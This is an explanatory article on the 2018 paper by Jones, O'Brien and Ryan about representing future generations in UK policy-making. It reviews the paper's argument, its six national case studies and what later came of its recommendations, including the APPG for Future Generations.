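# "Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making": the 2018 paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan

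## What is the paper, and what problem does it address?

*Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* is a 2018 paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan in the academic journal *Futures*. It addresses the problem that people who do not yet exist will live with the results of today's decisions but cannot vote on them or object to them. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan compare public institutions in Finland, Hungary, Singapore, Israel, Scotland and Wales that have tried to bring these people's interests into government, and use the comparison to make seven recommendations for the UK. They are particularly worried about global catastrophes, above all those caused by new technology.

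### Origin and authors

The paper began as a student project. In 2016 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies dangers to civilisation and the human species, supported the creation of a student group called the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society. According to CSER, the three authors studied how other countries represent future people as part of this group. They presented the work at CSER's first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk that same year, and a CSER research paper followed in 2017 under the title *Rights and Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-making*. CSER dates the journal version to 1 February 2018, though the volume of *Futures* containing it is dated September 2018. Before either date, the authors had already helped to set up a cross-party group in Parliament, which is the paper's first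 recommendation.

That volume was a special issue on catastrophic and existential risk, edited by Adrian Currie of CSER. CSER counted fifteen papers in it, on subjects as varied as supervolcanic eruptions, ecosystem collapse and the ban on chemical weapons. In their editorial, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) describe government institutions as a critical place for democratic reflection on technology, and introduce the paper on that basis. The paper's first audience already thought that extreme risks mattered, which partly explains why it contains little argument for that view. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) republished the text, open access, as chapter 22 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

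Jones led the project while writing a doctorate in international law. The doctorate was about who is entitled to a voice in global decision-making, according to an interview, CSER's *Dr Natalie Jones, Research Associate*. It dealt mostly with Indigenous peoples, while the paper addresses the same question for future generations. Jones was also a CSER research affiliate at the time, and CSER researchers supervised the paper, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the national assessment of university research. The university wrote the case study to demonstrate the centre's influence, so it had reason to stress the connection. Jones became a research associate at CSER in October 2019. Since 2022, Jones has been a policy advisor at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, working on the phase-out of oil and gas production,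 according to the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's *Dr Natalie Jones*. O'Brien and Ryan were students too, according to HuffPost's *To Save Generations Of Tomorrow, We Need To Change Political Decision-making Today*, an article by students behind the parliamentary group. The publisher's page for the 2024 reprint has a biography only of Jones.

### Why future people go unrepresented

Jones and colleagues argue that present political structures under-represent future people, partly because of short-termism, or presentism, the tendency of governments to favour present concerns over long-term ones. David Runciman, then head of politics at Cambridge, explained this tendency at the launch of the parliamentary group in January 2018 by saying that democracy gives power to people who are alive now, and that "most people prefer jam today rather than jam tomorrow" (Hanton, 2018, *New APPG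 launched to fight for Future Generations*).

The rest of the diagnosis is economic, and it would apply even to a patient government. Reducing a global risk benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety programme would cost Britain £10 billion and spare the world's living population £200 billion of expected losses, spread evenly. Britain has slightly under one per cent of the world's people, so its share of the gain is less than £2 billion. The programme is worthwhile for the world as a whole, but a Treasury that counts only British gains should refuse it. People in later centuries may well be most of the beneficiaries, but they cannot pay, lobby or vote, and the Treasury's calculation leaves out their gains. Jones and colleagues conclude that political actors clearly lack incentives to act, and that "market failure should be expected".

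Short-termism and free-riding are separate problems, and a national institution seems able to correct only short-termism. A body that speaks for future Britons might lead ministers to think further ahead, but it gives Britain no new reason to pay for the safety of the rest of the world unless its remit includes future people everywhere. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan concede part of this near the end of the paper, where they write that one country acting alone cannot deal with intergenerational inequality.

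Jones, O'Brien and Ryan take their definitions of risk from a 2016 report by the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event or process that would kill about 10% or more of the world's population, or do comparable damage. At today's population that means some 800 million deaths. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that would end human civilisation or lead to human extinction. In their editorial, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a risk is existential if intelligent life originating on Earth would die out prematurely or permanently and drastically lose its potential for development. If civilisation collapsed and recovered a thousand years later, the collapse would be existential under the definition Jones and colleagues use, but not under Bostrom's. The difference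 matters little to the paper, because Jones and colleagues never propose separate kinds of institution for catastrophic and existential risks.

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan separate risks by timing. Nuclear war or a pandemic could come in any given year. Catastrophic climate change and the dangers of emerging technologies may be unlikely today but will become much more likely later, and researchers understand them less well. The authors cite expert estimates of a "non-negligible" probability of catastrophic harm from emerging technologies, but give no figure.

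### What the authors take for granted

The paper's argument matters only if future people matter. Jones and colleagues assume that "we as a society" consider the rights and interests of future generations important, and say that a complete philosophical account is beyond their scope. They acknowledge the main difficulty in one clause, citing Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and then cite Axel Gosseries's survey of theories of intergenerational justice. They say that several such theories may support their assumption, but do not choose one.

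Parfit pointed out that present choices affect which people will exist. Suppose a government must decide whether to use up a natural resource or conserve it. Either policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive their children, so after two centuries the two policies would have produced entirely different populations. If the government uses up the resource, a woman born in 2230 might have a life that is hard but still worth living. She cannot complain that the government made her worse off, because she would never have existed if it had conserved the resource. Most people remain convinced that the depletion was wrong, but it is hard to say whom it wronged. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

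It is reasonable for a paper about parliamentary machinery to avoid Parfit's argument, but the omission matters because Jones, O'Brien and Ryan refer throughout to the *rights* of future generations and recommend putting such rights into law. A right normally has a holder, and his argument puts that holder in doubt. At the launch, Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and member of the House of Lords, instead treated the matter as one of duties, and Hanton reports her view that a modern focus on the rights of the living has left the unborn neglected. A duty to conserve could bind the living regardless of who is born later.

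Extinction is even harder to object to with an argument about representation. If nobody comes after us, no future people's interests go unrepresented, so one has to argue instead that it is bad for possible people never to exist, or that extinction is bad for some other reason. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan do not discuss this.

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan made a case for future people's rights in a 2017 version of the paper, which the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) summarised in *All parties for tomorrow* (2018). They argued that the living have an obligation not to restrict possible futures, and should also make sure that new legal rights come into being, and can be fulfilled, as technology and morality develop. The journal version leaves out this argument, and its title no longer includes the word "Rights".

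Taken literally, the assumption is a claim about public opinion, so it can be tested. Policy-makers often assume the opposite. In *Do people favour policies that protect future generations*, Graham, Bland and colleagues write that officials decide on behalf of a public they assume puts its own welfare well ahead of that of later generations. Some evidence supports Jones and colleagues, since British arguments about the national debt after 2010 were often about what today's voters owe to future citizens. But those disputes were about public spending, and they are weak evidence that people would be willing to pay for protection against an engineered pandemic.

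The assumption that society cares about future people is also in tension with the diagnosis that a democracy neglects them. Jones and colleagues need public concern to be real but poorly served by existing institutions, so that a new one could act on it. If voters instead want benefits now, as Runciman suggests, a new institution would be working against the electorate. Runciman told the launch that the issue "has to be contentious" and that a search for consensus would be drowned out. But Jones and colleagues hold that people across the political spectrum worry about short-termism, and they build their proposals on cross-party support.

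### The gap in earlier work

For decades, scholars had written about representing future people mostly as a question of environmental protection. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan point to work on climate change, resource depletion and biodiversity loss, and cite Edith Brown Weiss's 1990 article on fairness to future generations. *Giving a Voice to Future Generations*, an article on environmental law, also records repeated calls for offices that would advocate for the future, intervene in policy-making and advise on environmental issues.

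Jones and colleagues say that nobody had explored the problem in relation to technological risks. They name four fields:

- synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living organisms
- geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate
- distributed manufacturing, which moves production out of central factories to many small sites
- artificial intelligence

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan argue that, because of economic growth and technical change, people now alive endanger their successors far more than any past generation endangered its own. They use the same argument to answer the objection that earlier generations managed without a commissioner for the future.

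Their other claim to novelty, the UK setting, is weaker. They say only that such ideas "have not been fully explored" there, which is fair, but a debate was under way. In 2012 Rupert Read had proposed a house of "Guardians" with a veto over legislation, a plan they discuss. In April 2017 a London-based circle of researchers and campaigners debated whether the country needed a Commissioner for Future Generations to protect future people's interests, and FDSD's *Giving Tomorrow's Citizens A Voice Today* (2017) records support for such an office. Anderson, in *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, also set out possible reforms to the UK political system before turning to examples abroad. Jones and colleagues mainly added the concern with technology and extinction to this discussion.

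### The British setting

Since the late 1990s, the UK Parliament at Westminster has transferred power over many domestic matters, including health and education, to elected legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, an arrangement called devolution. England has no legislature of its own, so Westminster makes its laws. Jones and colleagues concentrate on England because Scotland and Wales already had bodies concerned with the future, but they also consider options for the whole UK. They do not discuss Northern Ireland. In practice, an English institution would have to sit at Westminster, which may be why the title refers to the United Kingdom and the abstract to England.

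Westminster is also sovereign. It can make or end any law, but according to UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority*, "no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change". The Institute for Government's *Constitutional entrenchment* (2023) explains that all Acts of Parliament have the same status, so a later Parliament can overturn even a clause that forbids repeal. The devolved legislatures do not share this sovereignty, as Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words / Parliamentary sovereignty* (2014) notes.

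An office to protect future people would be hard to entrench in Britain, because a government with a secure majority could abolish it by an ordinary Act. In a country like Hungary, lawmakers can write such an office into a constitution that is harder to change than ordinary law. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan answer that the obstacle is not absolute, as some statutes with long-term aims show, such as the Climate Change Act 2008. They put more hope in convention, the unwritten practice that governs much of what Parliament does and can itself make change difficult.

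Within Parliament, three kinds of body matter for what follows:

| Body | Members | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) | MPs and peers from several parties | Registered but informal, with no formal powers or public funding |
| Select committee | Members of one House | Formal; investigates policy or the work of government |
| Joint committee | Members of both the Commons and the Lords | Formal |

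An APPG usually depends on a secretariat, the outside staff or organisation that runs its meetings, research and administration. UK Parliament's *APPG officer roles* describes the groups as having "no official status within Parliament". Select committees, by contrast, exist to hold the government to account, and King's College London's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* explains the difference for researchers who confuse the two. Jones and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the committee they want. Their summary points call for a select committee in the longer term, but their detailed recommendation is for a joint one.

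### Method

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan base their recommendations on case studies of the six institutions. They describe each institution's structure, functions and degree of power, ask what helped it or led to its downfall, and then consider which lessons would carry over to Britain. Their sources are statutes, parliamentary papers, earlier studies, and many reports and web pages by the institutions themselves. They meant to include only institutions explicitly aimed at the interests of future generations, and to exclude those that help future people indirectly, such as environmental protection agencies. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a planning unit in the Prime Minister's Office, fits this rule badly, since by their own account it represents future interests "implicitly".

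Jones, O'Brien and Ryan judge an institution's success by three indicators. Impact is how much the institution has led present decision-makers to take later generations into account. Dialogue is whether it has increased and clarified discussion of intergenerational issues among politicians and the public. Longevity is whether it has lasted, which they regard as essential because such institutions tend to face challenges soon after their creation.

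Jones and colleagues rank impact among the most important of the three criteria, but admit that it is "necessarily vague". The institutions do such different things that any narrow definition would unfairly exclude some of them. They promise that the desirable kinds of impact will become clearer as the cases proceed, but never set a threshold or a common scale. Longevity is much easier to observe, since it needs only a start and end date, so it may count for more than it should. An institution can survive because it is useful or because it troubles nobody, and we can't tell which from its dates alone.

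## What did it find in the six countries, and what has happened there since?

The six institutions range from a Finnish committee with almost no formal power to a Hungarian commissioner who could call, with police backing, for a halt to environmental damage. The table combines Jones and colleagues' comparison with what has happened since.

| Institution | Dates | Place in government | Scope | Powers | Latest known status |
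|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993– | Parliamentary committee | The future in general, including technology | Research and advice | Reappointed after the 2023 election |
| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Prime Minister's Office | Risk and the future | Research, advice and training | Operating when the paper appeared |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005– | Company owned by Parliament's corporate body | The future in general | Research and events | Operating in 2025, under review |
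| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Elected by parliament, independent of government | Right to a healthy environment | Investigation and legal enforcement | Replaced by a deputy ombudsman |
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Part of parliament | Twelve policy areas, including technology | Opinions, initiating bills, delaying or blocking them | Closed |
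| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Appointed and funded by ministers | Sustainable development | Advice and reviews of public bodies | Operating; present commissioner serves until 2030 |

### Finland

Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 MPs, drawn from the parties in proportion to their seats in parliament. Every four years the prime minister commissions a report on the country's future, and the committee prepares a response. It also studies research on the future, discusses long-term problems with other parts of government and runs public events. It has little formal power over legislation and cannot act on complaints from citizens.

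Jones and colleagues still credit the committee with substantial impact, because it influences parliament's agenda and governments have tended to adopt its responses. They think it benefited from starting with cross-party and public support, in a country that already had a strong tradition of futures research. Its members can also lobby other politicians informally. They also think the committee has enough power to matter but too little to provoke a serious attempt to abolish it.

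There is much better evidence that the Finnish committee has lasted than that it has had an impact. It hosted a world summit of similar committees in Helsinki in 2022, and parliament appointed it again after the 2023 election. But Jones and colleagues name no law or budget that turned out differently because of it. When a government adopts the committee's response, it may also just be agreeing with its own MPs, since the governing parties will usually have a majority on a committee that mirrors parliament.

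### Singapore

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is a think tank inside the Prime Minister's Office, and its audience is mostly the civil service. It develops methods for thinking about the future and teaches them to officials. Its "Scenario Planning Plus" toolkit draws on chaos theory and research into cognitive biases, and it encourages officials to look for "weak signals", small signs that something important may be coming. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan like this approach because it allows for unlikely events with enormous consequences, such as global catastrophes. The Centre has also worked on more ordinary questions, such as how automation will affect the country's workforce.

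Jones and colleagues call the Centre broadly successful, but part of their evidence is praise from the head of the civil service in introductions to the Centre's own reports. They recognise that a unit so close to the prime minister could lose its freedom, or be closed, if it upset the wrong people, but they consider this unlikely because Singapore's government has valued scenario planning since the 1980s.

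They doubt that the model would transfer to Britain. The People's Action Party had governed Singapore for half a century, so ministers could plan far ahead without much fear of losing office. The party won again in 2025. Singapore is also small, young and short of natural resources, which makes its leaders anxious about national survival. They add, more speculatively, that its culture values collective prosperity more and individual freedom less. If these explanations are right, the Centre may be more a product of Singapore's long-term thinking than a cause of it, and a British copy would have to create demand for its own work.

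### Scotland

The Scottish Parliament set up the Futures Forum in 2005 to look beyond immediate political concerns. Its board includes members of the parliament, academics, officials and business leaders. Jones and colleagues report that it held more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but admit that its effect on policy is hard to assess. They also think its research covered too few subjects, possibly because Scotland's devolved powers are limited.

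The Forum is independent of the Scottish Government but not of Parliament. According to Scotland's Futures Forum, the Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body, which runs Parliament, owns the Forum's company and formally nominates its directors. In December 2024 the corporate body decided to review the Forum, and its *Review of Scotland's Futures Forum* (2025) proposed moving on to appraise options the following June.

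Some Scottish politicians wanted something closer to the Welsh model. In December 2022, Sarah Boyack, a Labour MSP, proposed a bill to create a commissioner. Of the 96 respondents to her consultation, 92% supported the bill, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025). The Scottish Government consulted on its own similar bill, including an independent commissioner, in December 2023 but then dropped it. Ministers preferred to reform the National Performance Framework, the set of national outcomes meant to guide Scottish public policy.

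Boyack introduced the bill in March 2025. It would have defined wellbeing and sustainable development in law, required public bodies to have "due regard" to both, and created a Future Generations Commissioner. The bill came at a bad time. In June a separate committee concluded that MSPs were proposing too many commissioners, sometimes as a "quick win" instead of fixing a public service. It wanted Parliament to create such offices only as a last resort. In September, Parliament agreed not to create any new advocacy-type commissioners.

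A majority of the committee examining the bill then declined to support it. According to the Scottish Parliament, members shared its aims but worried about duplicated work and about creating another commissioner. MSPs rejected the bill's general principles by 91 votes to 25, with 13 members not voting, the Scottish Parliament recorded. Scotland's International Development Alliance gives the date of the vote as 22 January 2026. Boyack complained that the governing Scottish National Party had promised such a bill in its manifesto, Pickering reported in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*.

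The proposal for a commissioner failed largely because MSPs thought existing bodies could do the work. Jones and colleagues had worried about a different kind of failure, in which politicians come to fear an office's powers. The Scottish office did not yet exist, and some people who responded to the committee thought it would have too few powers of scrutiny and enforcement. In June 2026 Carnegie UK (2026), a charitable foundation, proposed a Committee for the Future in the Scottish Parliament instead, which is much closer to the Finnish model.

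### Hungary

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan regard the Hungarian commissioner as one of the strongest representatives that future generations have had. Parliament elected the commissioner, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law and could not have belonged to a political party in the previous four years. The commissioner's main task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The commissioner investigated citizens' complaints, and many investigations led to legal action. Jones and colleagues count over 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successful.

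Handling individual complaints gave the office public legitimacy but used much of its resources, leaving less time for slow or global dangers. Its remit also covered only environmental questions.

After the Fidesz party came to power, it replaced Hungary's constitution and merged the country's four specialist commissioners into one ombudsman from January 2012. One of the ombudsman's deputies is still responsible for the interests of future generations. Under the 2011 law on the new office, the deputy can warn the ombudsman of a threat, take part in inquiries, and propose that the ombudsman open an inquiry or go to the Constitutional Court. The deputy cannot open an inquiry or go to the court alone, so future generations no longer have an independent investigator.

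Jones and colleagues think the commissioner's interventions against private and government interests probably created pressure to weaken the office. They also suspect that politicians and the public never understood its purpose well enough to defend it. Both explanations are plausible, but the merger affected all four commissioners, so it is hard to know how much this commissioner's treatment was a reaction to the office's work. The case also weakens the paper's contrast with Britain, because Hungary's constitution gave the office little protection once a single party could rewrite it.

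### Israel

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its commission in 2001 with a five-year mandate. The commissioner could not have been politically active in the previous two years, and had an advisory council of scientists, intellectuals, clergy and other public figures. The office could give opinions on bills and secondary legislation, and initiate its own bills. When the first commissioner's term ended, nobody appointed a successor. The official reason seems to have been cost, but Knesset members also said that the commission had received "too much authority to interfere in their work". That complaint is more direct evidence of a political backlash than Jones and colleagues have for Hungary.

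It is less clear how much authority the commissioner had. In the text, Jones and colleagues describe an "effective veto power" over legislation that did not comply with the interests of future generations, but their table lists a power to veto, without the word "effective". Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, gave a different description to a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, whose report was published as *Fit for the Future?* (2026). They said the post disappeared because of the commissioner's considerable powers, "including the ability to delay legislation".

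The descriptions are compatible if the commissioner could delay a bill long enough to stop it from passing. A week's delay might do that on the last day of a parliamentary session, but probably not in the middle of one. A power to delay is therefore the safer description. But neither Jones and colleagues nor the Welsh witnesses quote the relevant clause of the Knesset Law, so the commissioner may have had a formal veto.

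Israel's commission interests Jones and colleagues partly because the notes explaining the Knesset Law mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other technological developments. They call this the closest reference to existential risk in any of the six cases. Their table lists technology as a subject only for Israel, although they also say that Finland's committee "must cover" the implications of technological development for society. Israel differed in that its lawmakers had considered technology as a possible source of harm to later generations.

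### Wales: the Act and the commissioner

Wales went further than the others by placing duties on the whole public sector. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* applied to 44 public bodies when Jones and colleagues wrote, and to 56 by 2026. Each body must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, including a healthier, a more equal and a globally responsible Wales. It must also follow five "ways of working": thinking long-term, preventing problems, involving the public, collaborating with others and considering how its objectives affect one another.

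These duties mostly cover how public bodies make decisions. A health board choosing between extra hospital beds and a programme to prevent diabetes has to consider the effects in later decades, but the Act does not specify which to fund. Caer Smyth, a legal academic, told the Senedd committee that some of the duties could support a court challenge, though often a limited one because they concern procedure. Several witnesses said nobody had yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision.

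The commissioner's job is to promote sustainable development and act as a "guardian" of future generations' ability to meet their needs. Sophie Howe became the first commissioner in February 2016, and Derek Walker took over in 2023. Jones and colleagues attribute the office's creation partly to Welsh politicians' wish to distinguish themselves from England, cross-party support and a stronger environmental tradition. Supporters had also learned from the abolition of the UK Sustainable Development Commission to put the new body in statute.

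Jones and colleagues overstate the law when they call the commissioner's recommendations "binding" and write that public bodies are obliged to follow them. Under section 22 of the Act, a body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or it decides on an alternative course of action. It must publish its response and give reasons if it refuses, an arrangement lawyers call "comply or explain".

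The duty is also narrower than the paper implies. It applies only to recommendations from a formal review under section 20, not to the commissioner's ordinary advice. Howe conducted two such reviews, and by March 2026 Walker had conducted none. Walker told the Senedd committee that public bodies are "not required to deliver" on the recommendations. That slightly understates the duty, since a body can refuse only if it has a reason or an alternative, though it decides for itself whether the reason is good enough.

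### Wales: the record after ten years

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan thought it too early to judge the Welsh commissioner. There is now much more evidence, the most independent of which comes from the Auditor General, who must examine how public bodies apply the Act. In *No time to lose* (2025), Audit Wales found that the Act was changing conversations, long-term planning and some everyday decisions. But some bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Health bodies in particular had much more to do. When auditors visited four new regional committees in 2022, some people there seemed unaware that the Act applied to them, and only two of the four published their objectives on time.

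Prevention is perhaps the best test of whether long-term thinking has reached the budget, because the money has to come out of something that voters want today. The Auditor General's figures are discouraging:

- Spending on hospital and other secondary care rose by 39% in real terms between 2014–15 and 2022–23.
- Councils' core funding fell by 0.55% in real terms between 2014–15 and 2023–24.
- Welsh Government funding for culture and sport fell by 17% in real terms between 2014–15 and 2024–25.
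- The number of homeless people in temporary accommodation more than tripled between August 2020 and January 2025, from 3,577 to 11,203.

The Act did not cause these trends, and the pandemic, inflation and an ageing population would have strained any government. Still, one would hope for better from a public sector that was moving towards prevention. Walker asked the Welsh Government to ring-fence a growing budget for prevention. Ministers refused, arguing that ring-fencing reduces public bodies' control over their money and that preventive spending is hard to separate from other spending.

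Walker's figures are more positive. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) led to 50 recommendations, and 50 of the 56 public bodies had responded by July 2026, according to the Commissioner's *Cymru Can* (2026). Walker counts 22% of the recommendations as adopted and another 30% as accepted. Many of the rest were accepted only "in principle", which doesn't commit a public body to much. One result is that all 13 local partnerships of public services were working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the report.

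These numbers come from an office reporting on its own influence, and they mostly measure what public bodies agreed to do. In the official well-being statistics for 2025, some environmental measures improved, certain pay gaps narrowed and volunteering rose, but poverty persisted and healthy life expectancy fell. These results are weak evidence of the Act's effect, because nobody knows what Wales would have looked like without it. The Auditor General asked for a review of the Act in 2020 and asked again in 2025. By the end of that year, the Welsh Government had only considered how it might carry out an evaluation.

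In March 2026 the Senedd committee also found mixed progress, and concluded that implementation had been too slow. It heard from nearly 350 citizens. Few of them knew much about the Act, and many felt that public bodies ignored their views on anything important. The paper's second criterion is dialogue. The Act has attracted great interest abroad, and a large majority of the people the commissioner's office deals with say they understand it well, but it seems to have produced much less discussion among the Welsh public.

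The commissioner's funding is another weakness. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly 0.005% of that spending. Ministers appoint the commissioner and set the budget, so the office is less independent than it appears in the paper's table. A change in accounting rules has also made formal reviews, the office's strongest power, harder to afford, because it can no longer save up the reserves it used to pay for them.

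Witnesses disagreed about whether the office needs more power. Howe and the Auditor General both preferred encouraging culture change to much tougher enforcement, though Howe wanted commissioners to be able to go to court when a body failed to comply with a formal review. Critics said the Act lacked effective means of enforcement. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and moving the appointment and funding of the office to the Senedd, but it did not want to turn the commissioner into a regulator because public bodies might become less willing to cooperate.

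Wales has made only a little progress on the paper's main concern, global catastrophic and existential risks. Jones and colleagues saw no sign that the commissioner was considering them. The 2025 report contains several findings about climate and nature, but its only finding about a new technology is that the Welsh public sector is not adequately prepared to use artificial intelligence or manage its risks. That finding is about the readiness of public services rather than the engineered pandemics and other disasters that Jones and colleagues had in mind.

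The law may soon change. Plaid Cymru promised to review the Act with the commissioner, and in July 2026 Walker offered to help the new Welsh Government do so. The Senedd committee wants draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election.

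## What did it recommend for the UK, and what came of each proposal?

Jones and colleagues made seven recommendations. Only the first, a cross-party group in Parliament, came about as proposed. MPs and peers have since pushed for versions of two others (an assessment of long-term effects and a parliamentary committee), but the government supported neither.

Jones and colleagues deliberately chose modest proposals that politicians might accept, hoping that more radical change could follow. They thought that politicians abolish institutions strong enough to protect future people and tolerate only those too weak to do so. They rejected Rupert Read's plan for "Guardians" because institutions with a veto had not lasted.

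They also rejected two weaker ideas. They opposed an annual House of Commons debate on future generations, like the one for International Women's Day, because they feared a token event would make politicians complacent. They thought a Royal Commission, an inquiry the government appoints for a particular purpose, would be too narrow and too short. That objection isn't decisive, because they report that the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution lasted 40 years and had considerable influence.

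### An All-Party Parliamentary Group

Jones and colleagues wanted to start with an APPG because it would be easy to set up and would build support across parties. They say it needs only ten interested parliamentarians, while a joint committee needs Parliament to act through its standing orders. Politicians who disagree with their own party's line can use an APPG to bring a neglected subject into the party's debates, and charities can use it to reach politicians. Jones and colleagues hoped the APPG would eventually lead to a formal committee.

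The group registered in October 2017. *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton, 2021) names two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, as its founders. According to CSER, it launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and 17 other MPs and peers as members. One of them was the astronomer Martin Rees.

Students and other volunteers ran the APPG for Future Generations until March 2019. At that point, the group says, it had 23 members and held an event about every three months, which few parliamentarians attended. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, and Caroline Baylon, who had worked on defence and foresight, then took over as paid staff. Natasha Brian joined them in 2020. Membership reached 108 in June 2021. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, put the group's costs for the 13 months to that date at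 about £63,500, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff.

The money came from charitable funds. By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.)

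Hilton later described what happened to the group in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, posted under the username weeatquince (2025). Hilton could not raise enough money to expand the group, and cut back to one day a week in early 2021. Brian resigned in March 2022, and by the end of that year Baylon was running the secretariat almost alone. In early 2024 Baylon had to leave for the United States because of a family emergency, and the group could not afford to hire a replacement. It lost its registration that March because it had no secretariat. It registered again in November 2025, after Baylon returned, and held a joint event with a group of Ukrainian MPs that December. There is little public sign of its activity in 2026.

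The change of staff also shifted the group's focus, from long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemics under Hilton to defence, Ukraine and scenario planning under Baylon. Both followed the interests of the group's members, but Hilton suspects that some funders were for a time paying for work that did not closely match their own interests. A group with one member of staff will probably drift towards that person's expertise, whatever its founders intended.

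### The group's claimed effects

The secretariat claimed three effects on policy in Britain. It estimated how much of the outsiders' work to bring about a change was the group's, and separately the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. These are the secretariat's own figures, and it wrote its reports partly for its funders.

In April 2020 the House of Lords agreed to set up a committee on how the country assesses and manages risk. Rees and 16 other members of the APPG for Future Generations had backed the request. The group reported that nobody else was calling for an inquiry into risk management in general. That may be true, but the Covid pandemic also made that spring an unusually good time to ask for one.

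In a policy review in March 2021, the government promised "to review our approach to risk assessment". Hilton and Baylon had recently written a paper on the subject, and the Deputy National Security Adviser thanked Hilton for contributing to the policy review. Brian and Hilton claimed 85% of the credit, and thought there was a 67% chance that the government would not have acted without the group. They admitted that officials might already have been planning something similar, because success had come so easily.

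Brian and Hilton's boldest claim was to 95% of the credit for Scotland's plans for a commissioner. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP and vice-chair of the group, worked with the secretariat on a resolution that the party's conference passed in November 2020. The party then promised in its manifesto to make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions.

In December 2025 Hilton cut that figure to 45%, because other organisations had kept pressing for the change since 2021, and downgraded the importance of the change from medium to low. A month later MSPs rejected the bill that would have created the commissioner. Hilton also lowered the group's share of the credit for the work on risk to 50%, but thinks that work has had some results. The government now assesses some risks over five years instead of two, and seems to rely less on "reasonable worst-case"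 scenarios, which Hilton considers misleading. But the new head of resilience has no statutory powers, and the public rules on spending have not changed to favour long-term resilience.

Brian and Hilton had estimated that the group produced one major policy success for each £35,000 it spent, based on three successes and spending of about £101,500 between March 2019 and June 2021. Hilton's revised shares of the credit reduce this to about one and a half successes at roughly £70,000 each, or one for about £100,000 without Scotland. That would still be cheap if the government has become better at anticipating disasters, but Hilton notes that much of the relevant work is not public.

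The group never published its main research project, an inquiry into long-term policy-making that took evidence from former heads of the civil service, a former ambassador to NATO and the economist Angus Deaton, among others. According to Hilton's retrospective, the near-final draft had very good content but was out of date, and Baylon planned to rewrite it.

### Long-term risks in Explanatory Notes, and Lord Bird's bill

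The second recommendation was a law requiring the government to describe the long-term risks of each of its bills in the Explanatory Note, the plain-language explanation published with the bill. Jones and colleagues give this only a few lines, as one example of a small measure that could improve risk management, and call for research into others. They do not discuss who would check the government's description, which matters because ministers have little reason to draw attention to the dangers of their own legislation.

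Parliament has passed no such law. The APPG for Future Generations and the School of International Futures, a charity that promotes long-term thinking, piloted a voluntary substitute called Future Check. The APPG says volunteers examined bills it considered a priority, using a method that covers more than 40 areas of impact, and that a second volunteer reviewed each assessment. Brian and Hilton report mostly positive initial feedback. Ministers could ignore a Future Check, unlike an official statement of risk.

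John Bird, a member of the House of Lords and co-chair of the APPG, tried to go much further. Lord Bird founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell, and in 2019 began a campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill along the lines of the Welsh Act. A House of Lords Library summary, quoted in a comment on Brian and Hilton's report, lists its main provisions in 2020. The bill would have:

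- required an impact assessment for any proposed change in public spending, taxation or policy
- created a UK commissioner for future generations
- set up a joint committee of Parliament on future generations
- required the government to publish indicators of progress towards a set of wellbeing goals
- made certain companies report on how their activities affected those goals

The bill included broader versions of two of the paper's recommendations and added a commissioner, which Jones and colleagues had not asked for. They had argued that a British institution should not have substantive powers at first.

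In March 2020 the government replied that it could not support the bill "as it stands". Lord Bird's team and the APPG's secretariat then redrafted it to appeal more to a Parliament with a large Conservative majority. In May 2021 the bill came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills, which gave it priority. In June the Conservative MP Simon Fell took up a version in the Commons. Brian and Hilton report that only three peers spoke against Lord Bird's bill in the main debate.

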